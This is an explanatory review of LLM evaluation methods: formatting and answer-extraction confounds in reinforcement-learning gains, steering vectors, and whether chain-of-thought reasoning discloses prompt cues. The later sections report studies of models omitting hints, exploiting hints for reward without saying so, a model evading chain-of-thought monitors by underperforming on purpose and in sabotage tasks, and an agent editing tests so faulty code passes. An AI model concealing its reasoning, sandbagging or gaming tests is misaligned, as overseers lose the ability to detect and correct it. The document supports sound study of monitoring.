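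Two measurements of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 before training differ by 14.9 points. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4%, while Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3%. The gap is about 70% of the gain from training with random rewards and half of the gain from correct ones. Changing the prompt can also raise the score without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt that raised it by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

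However, subtracting 64.3 from the trained model's published score would not give its true gain, because the better evaluation might have raised that score too. A fair comparison evaluates both models in the same way. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for several other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Model | MATH-500 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 64.3 | |
| LIMR | 76.5 | +12.2 |
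| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | +12.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | +15.1 |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | +18.6 |

Reinforcement learning produced substantial gains even with a stronger baseline, although ordinary instruction tuning produced larger ones. The results were worse for models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which could already write long reasoning. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several maths tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement.

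Their results also show why repeated runs matter for fine-tuning. Scores varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and were least stable on small tests. The 2024 AIME test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three possible explanations, besides formatting, for the gains from random rewards. The training algorithm may amplify useful habits the model already had, strong models may improve under almost any reward, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

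### The same outputs with different extractors

The 2025 re-evaluations changed prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction together, so they can't show how much of the gain was formatting. Lyu isolates extraction by scoring the same saved outputs several times. On 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B typically ended with something like "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it put the letter in a box. The measured gain from training depended on where the extractor looked:

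| Where the extractor looks | Gain |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | +30.6 |
| In a box or after a phrase such as "the answer is" | +9.8 |
| In a box, then for letters elsewhere in the text | +1.0 |
| Only for a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu uses the second extractor as the reference and calls the difference between 30.6 and 9.8 the format gain, which makes up 68% of the reported improvement. Even 9.8 is probably too high, because the second extractor misses some of the original model's answers that the third one finds.

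Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors but 4.0 with Lyu's reference extractor, so 82% of the reported gain came from formatting. That share was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies instead. It was 75% when Lyu included every comparison with a nonzero reported gain, not only those with a clear positive gain.

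These percentages don't apply to the gains published with the models, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied box-first extractors to tests where the developers don't use such extractors. The result also varied greatly between models. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another method, formatting accounted for only 2.1% of the gain (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The original model in that pair already used the box when asked.

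Steering can produce the same kind of formatting gain. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, identified internal features that became stronger when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths. They then steered the original model along those features. They counted an answer under strict accuracy only if it was correct and inside the required tag, and under lenient accuracy if it was correct in any format. The last column here divides strict accuracy by the share of replies with a tag:

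| | Strict accuracy | Replies with a tag | Accuracy among tagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0% | 9.2% | 54% |
| Original model, steered | 19.2% | 60.0% | 32% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% | 33% |

Steering appears to raise accuracy by 14 points when untagged replies count as wrong, but to lower it by 22 points when they are excluded. Lenient accuracy changed only modestly, so both numbers mostly reflect which replies had a tag. The apparent loss is also very uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case the 54% would come from only 11 tagged replies.

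Random directions didn't reproduce the peak in strict accuracy, so the features seem to control formatting. But longer training changed more than the format. After another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues interpret as a modest improvement in reasoning.

Fine-tuning studies can also train a second model only to follow the format, as a control. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compares its method, which rewards a model for being confident, with a reward for correct formatting alone. The confidence reward generally did better, but in some cases the two performed similarly or the format reward did slightly better.

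### What a paper should report

A paper on steering or fine-tuning should give the parse rate for every condition, including the repeated run and the random-direction control. It should give the worst-case bounds next to any estimate that drops unreadable replies. For steering, it should also include strengths at which the replies remain about as readable as before. In the gamble example, a weaker vector might give the following results, with the earlier ones in the last row:

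| α | Readable replies | B | Effect after dropping failures | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | 49 | | |
| 2 | 195 | 62 | +6.8 | +4.5 to +9.0 |
| 4 | 140 | 70 | +25.0 | +8.5 to +40.5 |

The effect at α = 2 is smaller, but the missing answers leave much less doubt about it. Sampling error is still a problem at both strengths. More runs would reduce it, but they would not narrow the bounds at α = 4 if 30% of the steered replies remained unreadable. Similar parse rates do not remove this uncertainty when both are low. If 140 replies were readable in each condition, the choices in the 60 unreadable ones could still differ between conditions.

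People can narrow the bounds by checking the unreadable replies by hand. Suppose they find a clear choice in 40 of the 60 unreadable replies with steering, and 12 of those choose B. They also find a clear choice in all 4 unreadable replies without steering, and 1 of those chooses B. The gambling rate without steering is then exactly 25%. With steering, it is between 82/200 = 41% and 102/200 = 51%, depending on how many of the 20 remaining replies are counted as B, so the effect is between +16 and +26 percentage points. The people checking shouldn't know which condition a reply came from, in case they expect steered replies to favour B.

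The paper should also name its extractor and give results from at least one other that looks for answers in different places, because using the same extractor for both conditions can still distort the measured effect. In one of Lyu's pilots with a Llama 3.1 8B pair, even the reference extractor showed a 19-point loss because training had moved answers away from the places it checks. If researchers publish every raw reply, others can try new extractors without running the model again.

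## Whether the reasoning mentions a cue in the prompt that changed the answer

Once the evaluator has reliable answer letters for both runs, she can read the reasoning in the replies whose answers changed. If a reply switched to the option that the professor prefers, she can check whether the reasoning mentions him. This shows whether the model disclosed the cue, but not whether it needed the reasoning to reach its new answer.

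### The cue test

A cue test has four steps:

1. Ask every question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours an option the model did not pick.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued option.
4. Count how many of those replies give the cue as a reason for the answer.

The disclosure rate is the share of switches in which the model's reasoning cites the cue as a reason. Suppose that in a larger version of the gamble evaluation, the model switches from A to B in 300 scenarios when the evaluator adds the professor's remark, and its reasoning cites the remark as a reason in 90 of them. The disclosure rate is then 90/300 = 30%.

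Some of the 300 would have switched anyway. To estimate how many, the evaluator repeats the run without the remark and finds that 40 scenarios move from A to B. The remark therefore caused about 260 switches. If all 90 disclosures are among those 260, the corrected rate is

90 / (300 − 40) = 90/260 ≈ 35%

The evaluator can't tell which 40 switches were due to chance, and a model that would have gambled anyway may still cite the professor in support. If all 40 chance switches included a disclosure, only 50 disclosures would be left for the 260 caused switches, a rate of 19%. If disclosure was equally common in both groups, the rate would be 30%.

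Chance matters more with two options than with four. In the gamble evaluation, every random change from A is a switch to B, while in a four-option exam a random change can land on any of three other options, only one of which is cued.

The count also depends on what qualifies as giving the cue as a reason. "The professor prefers B, and his expertise should count for something" clearly qualifies. "The professor prefers B, but let me work it out" mentions his preference without giving it as a reason, even if the model then picks B.

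### From planted biases to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they added biases to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts contained worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority figure. The biases changed the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned the biases.

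Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to newer models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint in MMLU and GPQA questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct outcomes made acknowledgement slightly more common at first, but the improvement levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

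Young's study of 12 open-weight models repeats this design with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. For each question, all six hints point to the same randomly chosen wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reasoning depends on the hint to reach its answer. By this measure, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

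Young also classified the same replies with a keyword search, and sent those without a match to a panel of three other models. The two methods give quite different results for some hints:

| Hint | Switches | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
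| Metadata in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The hint closest to the one in the gamble evaluation is a professor's opinion. Its disclosure rate is 97% by keyword search, which counts any statement that a professor believes something, and 54% when Claude judges whether the answer depends on that opinion. Models evidently mention the opinion nearly every time but present it as a reason for their answer much less often.

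The ranking of models changes between the two methods in Young's figures, although he reports that it is stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh according to Claude and first according to the keywords and panel, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. The panel also saw at most 4,000 characters of each model's thinking, so it would miss a hint that a model mentions only near the end of a long trace. A typical trace from the wordiest model is 3,818 tokens, or roughly 15,000 characters.

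Young suggests that models tend not to disclose deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer, while safety training makes them more likely to discuss stolen answers openly. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because he ran each question without a hint only once, and outputs from models on remote servers can vary between runs even at the temperature of zero he used.

If a second run without a hint would have moved 3% of the answers to the hinted option, about 179 of the 5,976 runs for each hint would have switched anyway. Those runs would make up 6% of the switches under the unauthorised-answer hint, but 28% under the earlier-conversation hint. If none of them counted as disclosures, excluding them would raise the disclosure rates to 84% and 49%, and narrow the gap between the two hints from 44 points to 35. The uncorrected rate is therefore too low for the hint that changes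 the fewest answers, but correcting it leaves most of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint 74.8% of the time in Young's study, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of what counts as acknowledgment. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the wording of the hint and the judge as well as the model. It may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. In work by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on a set of logic puzzles.

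### Details mentioned in passing

Many influences in ordinary prompts are less obvious than a professor's endorsement. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (August 2026), Duzan and Stickland presented the same influence to seven reasoning models in two ways. In the implicit version, the user mentions a detail in passing, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. In the explicit version, the user tells the model to act on the detail and not to reveal that it did.

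A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning. It knew which detail to look for, but not whether the model's answer had changed. These are the shares of changed answers in which it detected the influence:

| Task | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Hard exam questions, with a positional pattern in the examples | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% |
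| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% |

The two-option task is the closest published match to the gamble evaluation, since it also has no correct answer. The detail always counted against the option the model had picked without it, and it reversed 31% to 53% of choices, depending on the model. The monitor found the cause in only about one in six reversals, and in no more than 40% for any model. A researcher reading the same reasoning would probably attribute most of these reversals to price or convenience.

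People who labelled 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts agreed with it 88% of the time, so monitor errors are unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates. For the three Claude models, however, the monitor read summaries, which may have left out a passing mention of the cue.

The explicit version also gives the model an instruction to follow, because the user asks it to act on the detail. The monitor counts "they want the other airline, so I'll pick that" as a detection, so the 62% partly measures how often models mention their instructions. This supports Duzan and Stickland's conclusion that tests that instruct models to conceal something overestimate how much reasoning reveals about influences that nobody asked for. The library task shows that models sometimes discuss passing details, but the paper doesn't establish why they did so there and not when choosing a flight.

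Detection in the two-option task fell to 5% when the researchers added a system prompt like those developers write to keep a model focused on practical considerations. The models still changed their choices almost as often as before. An evaluator who copies a deployed assistant's system prompt into her test should therefore expect it to affect disclosure, even if it barely affects the decisions.

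### When acting on the cue takes several steps

The statement "Airline A mistreats its workers" can affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning, because the model can connect the two while computing a single token. Duzan and Stickland tested whether models disclose the influence more often when the connection takes too many steps for that. They split the fact into a chain of statements and scattered them through the prompt, so the model had to find them as well as combine them. One statement might say that Airline A operates under licence from a second company, another that the second company contracts its ground handling to a third, and another that regulators fined the third for withholding overtime pay.

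They checked that the chains were long enough by asking each model to match options to facts with and without reasoning. Six links were enough to make most models fail without reasoning, but the chains had to have fifteen links for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Detection in the two-option task rose from 12% to 51% for the details that the researchers could rewrite this way. The rate for Opus rose from 6% to 76%, while the rate for Grok 3 Mini rose only from 31% to 33%. Detection stayed about the same in the library task, where it was already high.

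The remaining 49% is puzzling because, if a model can't connect the airline to the fine without writing out the chain, the chain should appear in the text whenever the fine caused the reversal. Some reversals may have had another cause, such as chance or the extra company names in the prompt. In other cases, the model may have traced the chain without linking it to its choice, or a summary may have dropped it. The result still supports the limited rule that reasoning mentions a cue more often when the model has to work to use it, but most cues in evaluations, including the professor's remark, take no work to use.

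### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first released in 2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for mismatches in ordinary questions, because a critic could say that planted hints create an artificial problem. They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" The correct answer is Yes to one question in each pair and No to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself.

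One pair of questions compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those wrong replies, the reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these two arguments might find it persuasive.

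The researchers collected ten answers to each question and flagged a pair of questions if it met all three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points. The model also had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

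By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. These are shares of all pairs, including those where nothing influenced the model, so they can't be compared with Young's disclosure rates. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still counted as unfaithful.

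Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the contradictions as rationalisation, in which the model is already biased towards an answer and then builds an argument for it. They acknowledge that reversing a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then lead to the answer. In that case the reasoning would be a fair account of each decision, even though the two decisions conflict. However, they also found that the models' internal states partly encoded the bias before any reasoning began, which makes rationalisation more likely but does not prove that the bias caused the answers.

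The evaluator can use this method without planting a cue. She can ask "Is the gamble the better choice?" in one run and "Is the certain payment the better choice?" in another. If the model consistently answers yes to both, the wording affects its answer, and reasoning that discusses only money and risk omits the influence of the wording.

### The objection that omission is only incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models often leave out hints but object to calling their reasoning unfaithful for that reason. A model's answer depends on an enormous number of computations spread across the model, and a short text can report only a few of the factors involved. Someone who says she chose a flat for its rent and light may not mention that a friend recommended it. Her explanation is incomplete but still true, because the rent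 and light did matter to her.

They first reproduced the usual result. With three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the switches. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata and black squares that marked the suggested option. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

The simplest test replaced the model's reasoning with three dots, left the hint in the prompt and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for a larger model, so in those cases the model needed its reasoning to reach the hinted answer. In the other cases, the hint was enough without any reasoning. With the metadata hint, the larger models almost always gave the same answer when dots replaced their reasoning, except for Qwen-3-32B on one dataset.

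Another test is to train the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and check whether its direct answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the reasoning texts that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This standard is easy to meet, because one such step is enough for the whole text to pass, and longer texts have more chances to contain one. The test also doesn't show whether the hint changed the answer, because forgetting that the gamble averages $60 could change a model's choice whether or not a professor's hint had been decisive.

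The researchers also sampled each question 128 times and calculated the probability that at least one of k replies mentions the hint. If n replies switched to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 and stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. It hardly rose for the other two hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight limits on length, since more attempts bring out the missing mention.

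The measure can't support that conclusion, because it rises with k whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. If 13% of a model's replies mention the professor, the probability that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, but someone who reads a single reply will see no mention of him 87% of the time. A mention rate close to zero would produce the nearly flat curves for the other hints. The experiment also drew more replies without making any of them longer, so it doesn't test whether length was the problem. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted a hint than when it disclosed one, which counts against a shortage of space.

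The judge model that looked for mentions was also inaccurate. Compared with the researchers' labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on replies that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held. That check doesn't cover faithful@k, where the chance of a false alarm grows with each attempt. A judge that wrongly reports a mention in 5% of replies will report at least one false mention in 16 replies more than half the time.

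Their remaining evidence is better. They decoded the models' intermediate activations and found words such as "Stanford" among the leading candidates at points where the written text never used them. The hint was therefore active while the model wrote reasoning that omitted it, but this alone fits equally well with the model concealing the hint or with its written reasoning being incomplete. When they placed reasoning from hinted runs under the original prompt, it often raised the probability of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

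Given this objection, we can't conclude that the reasoning had nothing to do with the answer just because it omits the professor. The objection doesn't change the disclosure rates, and Zaman and Srivastava themselves call the cue test a useful measure of what models report. The comparisons between passing details and explicit instructions also hold, because they concern what a reader can detect.

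Incomplete reasoning is still a serious problem when the question is why a decision changed. The evaluator changed one thing between her two runs. The gamble's $60 average, which the reasoning mentions, may explain why B is attractive, but the average was the same in the first run, when the model chose A. To explain the difference, the reasoning would have to mention the professor, or at least contain something that his remark had changed.

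### Making models mention cues

If omitting the cue is a reporting habit, it may be possible to change the habit without changing the decisions. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tried this in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026) by adding a vector for acknowledging cues to the activations of three models. They used four of the hints from the earlier work and three sets of exam questions.

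The vector worked reliably only for Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. With the professor hint, the share of its reasoning that mentioned the cue rose by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6 on GPQA. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, hardly changed on any of these benchmarks, and Qwen 3.5 9B improved slightly, only on GPQA. A vector built from one cue or dataset worked about as well on another, provided that the model responded to steering there at all.

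Steering might have made the cue more prominent and led the model to follow it more often, but the results give little sign of that:

| Gemma 3 12B | Picks the cued answer | Mentions the cue | Doesn't mention it, when picking the cued answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professor hint | 32% → 35% | 62% → 89% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA, all four hints | 71% → 70% | 47% → 54% | 48% → 42% |

The large apparent gain in disclosure on MMLU may not be real, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't restrict the test to answers that the cue had changed. After steering, the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning in 89% of cases and picked the cued answer in 35%, so in at least 54% of cases it mentioned a cue that it didn't follow. The vector may have made the model mention cues more often, whether or not they influenced its answer.

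Many changes in individual replies also cancel out in the net figures. On GPQA with the professor hint, steering added a mention of the hint to 22% of Gemma 3 12B's replies and removed one from 16%, for a net gain of 6 points. A single model judged all the replies, and nobody checked its labels against human readings.

### From disclosure to monitorability

Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect or predict a specified behaviour. A high disclosure rate isn't enough for this, because a reader also needs the reasoning to be free of false claims of influence. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, score both with the geometric mean

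G-mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose a monitor flags every reply that cites the professor as a reason:

| | Cites him when influenced | Cites him when not influenced | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that nearly always cites him | 90% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Model that cites him selectively | 35% | 5% | 0.58 |

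The first model has a much higher disclosure rate, but its reasoning doesn't indicate when the professor mattered. Duzan and Stickland report the square of this measure for their implicit details, which was 0.16 for the two-option task, 0.18 for the exam questions, 0.49 for the ratings and 0.81 for the software libraries. Earlier, broader tests by Guan and colleagues found roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

Reasoning can also be monitorable without disclosing what caused a decision. If a programming agent writes that it will edit a test so that its faulty code passes, a monitor can stop it, even if the text doesn't explain what led the agent to cheat. In the gamble evaluation, a model's reasoning might discuss the $120 at length whenever the prompt includes the professor's remark, but never mention the professor. A reader could learn to use that pattern to predict when the model will choose the gamble,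 even though the disclosure rate would be zero.

Hase and Potts trained models by rewarding reasoning from which a second model, the monitor, could predict how the first would have answered without the cue. The reward was the same whether the model followed the cue or ignored it, as long as its reasoning made clear which it did. Training raised the monitor's score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. Because an answer that matches the cue already suggests influence, they also ran a monitor that saw only the answer, to isolate what the reasoning adds.

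The improvement didn't extend to cues that argue against an option. A model trained on "the professor prefers B" may therefore still not mention "the professor warns against A" in its reasoning, even though both cues could push the gambling rate in the same direction.

### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reads its models' full reasoning to look for misbehaviour, internally and after release. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes went undetected in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking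 text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from evaluations in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, a model that misbehaves less often can still be harder to catch when it does. Duzan and Stickland's monitor missed more when nobody had told the model to conceal anything, which suggests that the absence of such instructions is only partly reassuring.

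The decline may also occur when models are not instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes lower monitorability in its standard evaluations, according to a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The passage distinguishes conditions in which OpenAI gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring from those in which it did not. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the difference arose only because Astra wrote less, comparing outputs of similar length should have removed most of it.

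These evaluations measure whether the reasoning contains evidence of misbehaviour, not how often Astra would mention a finance professor. But they make it risky to assume that a disclosure rate measured on an older model holds for a newer one. In response, OpenAI calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

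## What the reasoning says when the model's internal activations are changed

Unlike the professor's remark, a steering vector adds no text to the prompt that the model could mention in its reasoning. Suppose the evaluator adds a vector for risk-taking while the model is choosing between the $50 payment and the gamble, and the model switches from A to B. It isn't obvious what an honest explanation of that switch would include.

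The model may have no way to tell that it was steered. In the earlier example, steering changed the activations to (2, 2, 0.5). Another prompt might have produced the same three numbers without steering, and the model couldn't tell the two cases apart from those numbers alone. The model might be able to detect steering with a large α, which can push the activations to values that ordinary text never produces, but a small α may leave nothing to detect.

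A reader could hold the steered model's reasoning to any of three standards:

- Noticing the interference: "Something seems to be pushing me towards the gamble."
- Naming the consideration that gained weight: "The chance of $120 matters more to me than the chance of getting nothing."
- Giving premises that support the answer: "The gamble averages $60, and the stakes are small."

Supporting premises are the easiest for the model to provide and the least informative. The gamble averaged $60 before the steering too, so citing that average doesn't explain why the decision changed. Naming the consideration behind the new decision would show the evaluator what had changed. The model could do this without knowing about the vector, just as someone who has had two drinks can truthfully say she feels like taking a risk without mentioning the drinks. To notice the interference, the model would have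 to distinguish the vector's effect from its normal processing.

### Predicting the answer before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues also studied what steered models write. They first asked whether their five small models had an answer before writing any reasoning. The four tasks were to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a set of clues about the order of three objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Every prompt included four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

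They recorded the activations at that last colon for 500 training examples per task and built a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. They averaged the activations for examples where the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), w would be (2, −1). The probe's score for a new example is the cosine of the angle between the example's activations and w. Activations of (2, 0) would score 0.89, which suggests a yes, and (0, 2) would score −0.45, which suggests a no. The researchers randomised which letter stood for yes, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter, A or B.

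They measured its success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen yes than to a randomly chosen no, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. These are the ranges across the five models, with three other measures of how much the reasoning mattered:

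| Task | AUC of the probe | Accuracy change from reasoning | Answers changed when dots replace the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
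| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 correct replies for each model and task. They either replaced the reasoning with three dots or had GPT-5 make small edits so that it implied the opposite answer. The model then wrote only the conclusion.

Cox and colleagues conclude that models often commit to an answer before reasoning, but that in logical deduction, where the probes did worst, the models work out the answer as they write. The first claim fits the social acceptability results, where the probe was nearly perfect and removing the reasoning changed almost nothing. The second is harder to reconcile with the table. Three of the five models changed at most 2% of their logic answers when dots replaced the reasoning, so they are unlikely to have needed the written steps. They may have worked out the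 answer from the prompt just before giving it, after the colon where the probe was applied, without using any written reasoning.

A probe can predict a model's answer accurately even if the model hasn't committed to that answer before reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B on sports questions, the probe's AUC was 0.956, yet about half of the answers changed without the reasoning. The probe may be detecting something about the question, such as a mismatch between the athlete and the sport, that the reasoning then uses. Cox and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that the probes find general concepts such as plausibility, which determine the answer in context, rather than a stored "my answer is A".

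Misleading reasoning can change an answer that a model reached early. On anachronism questions, the models hardly needed their reasoning, but a corrupted version of it changed their answers more than half the time. So if steering makes a model write a false premise, that premise may influence the answer as well as justify it.

### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

The researchers then used w to steer each model away from answers it had got right. In one sports question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards yes at α = 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and changed its answer.

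To sort such replies, GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from what the model had written. Here are the resulting categories, with made-up replies to the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw":

| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: "Messi is a footballer. Free throws belong to basketball. Implausible." | Non-entailment: "Messi is a footballer. Free throws belong to basketball. Plausible." |
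| A false premise | Confabulation: "Messi is a basketball player. Free throws belong to basketball. Plausible." | Hallucination: "Messi is a tennis player. Free throws belong to basketball. Plausible." |

In one case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B had to judge the statement that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall. It wrote "We know limes are the cheapest" and then called the statement implausible.

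The judge labelled a random sample of 200 flipped replies twice. In the first round it found 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and 5 cases of sound reasoning. Confabulation and non-entailment, the two patterns Cox and colleagues had predicted, made up less than half of the sample. Hallucination became more common as steering got stronger, so the mix at low strengths was probably different.

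The second round gave the same label in 81.5% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.68. Most disagreements involved hallucination. Of the 47 replies the judge first labelled as confabulation, it labelled 13 as hallucination in the second round. This comparison measures only the judge's consistency, not whether its labels are correct. The judge was also told that every answer was incorrect, which may have made it more likely to find a fault in the premises.

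The categories alone also can't show that steering caused a wrong answer. Any wrong answer involves a false premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow, so an unsteered model's ordinary mistakes would fall into the same three categories. Under weak steering, Qwen 2.5 1.5B read that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament and inferred that Ada finished above Mel. The judge called this confabulation, but the model gets about a third of these logic questions wrong without any steering. Linking the pattern to the vector would require classifying ordinary errors, and flips caused by random vectors, in the same way.

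Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against a general breakdown, because the model has to pick a falsehood that supports the steered answer. Calling Messi a basketball player, for example, makes a free throw plausible. The argument is reasonable, but the sample includes only replies whose answers flipped. If steering scrambled facts at random, Messi would sometimes become a tennis player and sometimes a basketball player, and the answer would be more likely to flip in the second case. The errors in the sample would then look purposeful even though they were random. Counting false premises in steered replies that did not flip would help distinguish the two explanations.

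A false premise that looks chosen to support the answer may instead reflect an error in what the model recalls. The vector may have changed what the model retrieves about Messi, after which it reasoned correctly from the mistake. Or it may have pushed the model towards "plausible", and the model then wrote a premise to fit that answer. The researchers could test this by asking the steered model in a separate conversation which sport Messi plays. If it answers football, the false premise is specific to that argument rather than part of the model's general knowledge under steering. The question should be open-ended, because a vector that pushes towards yes would also do so for "Is Messi a basketball player?"

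In the gamble evaluation, an evaluator can still check some premises against the prompt, such as a false claim by the steered model that the gamble pays $150. But most steered reasoning could be sound, because the gamble does pay $60 on average, and choosing it follows if the model accepts the risk. Many of the flips would then belong in the cell that Cox and colleagues expect to be empty, where the premises are true and the conclusion follows, and the classification would not show what had changed.

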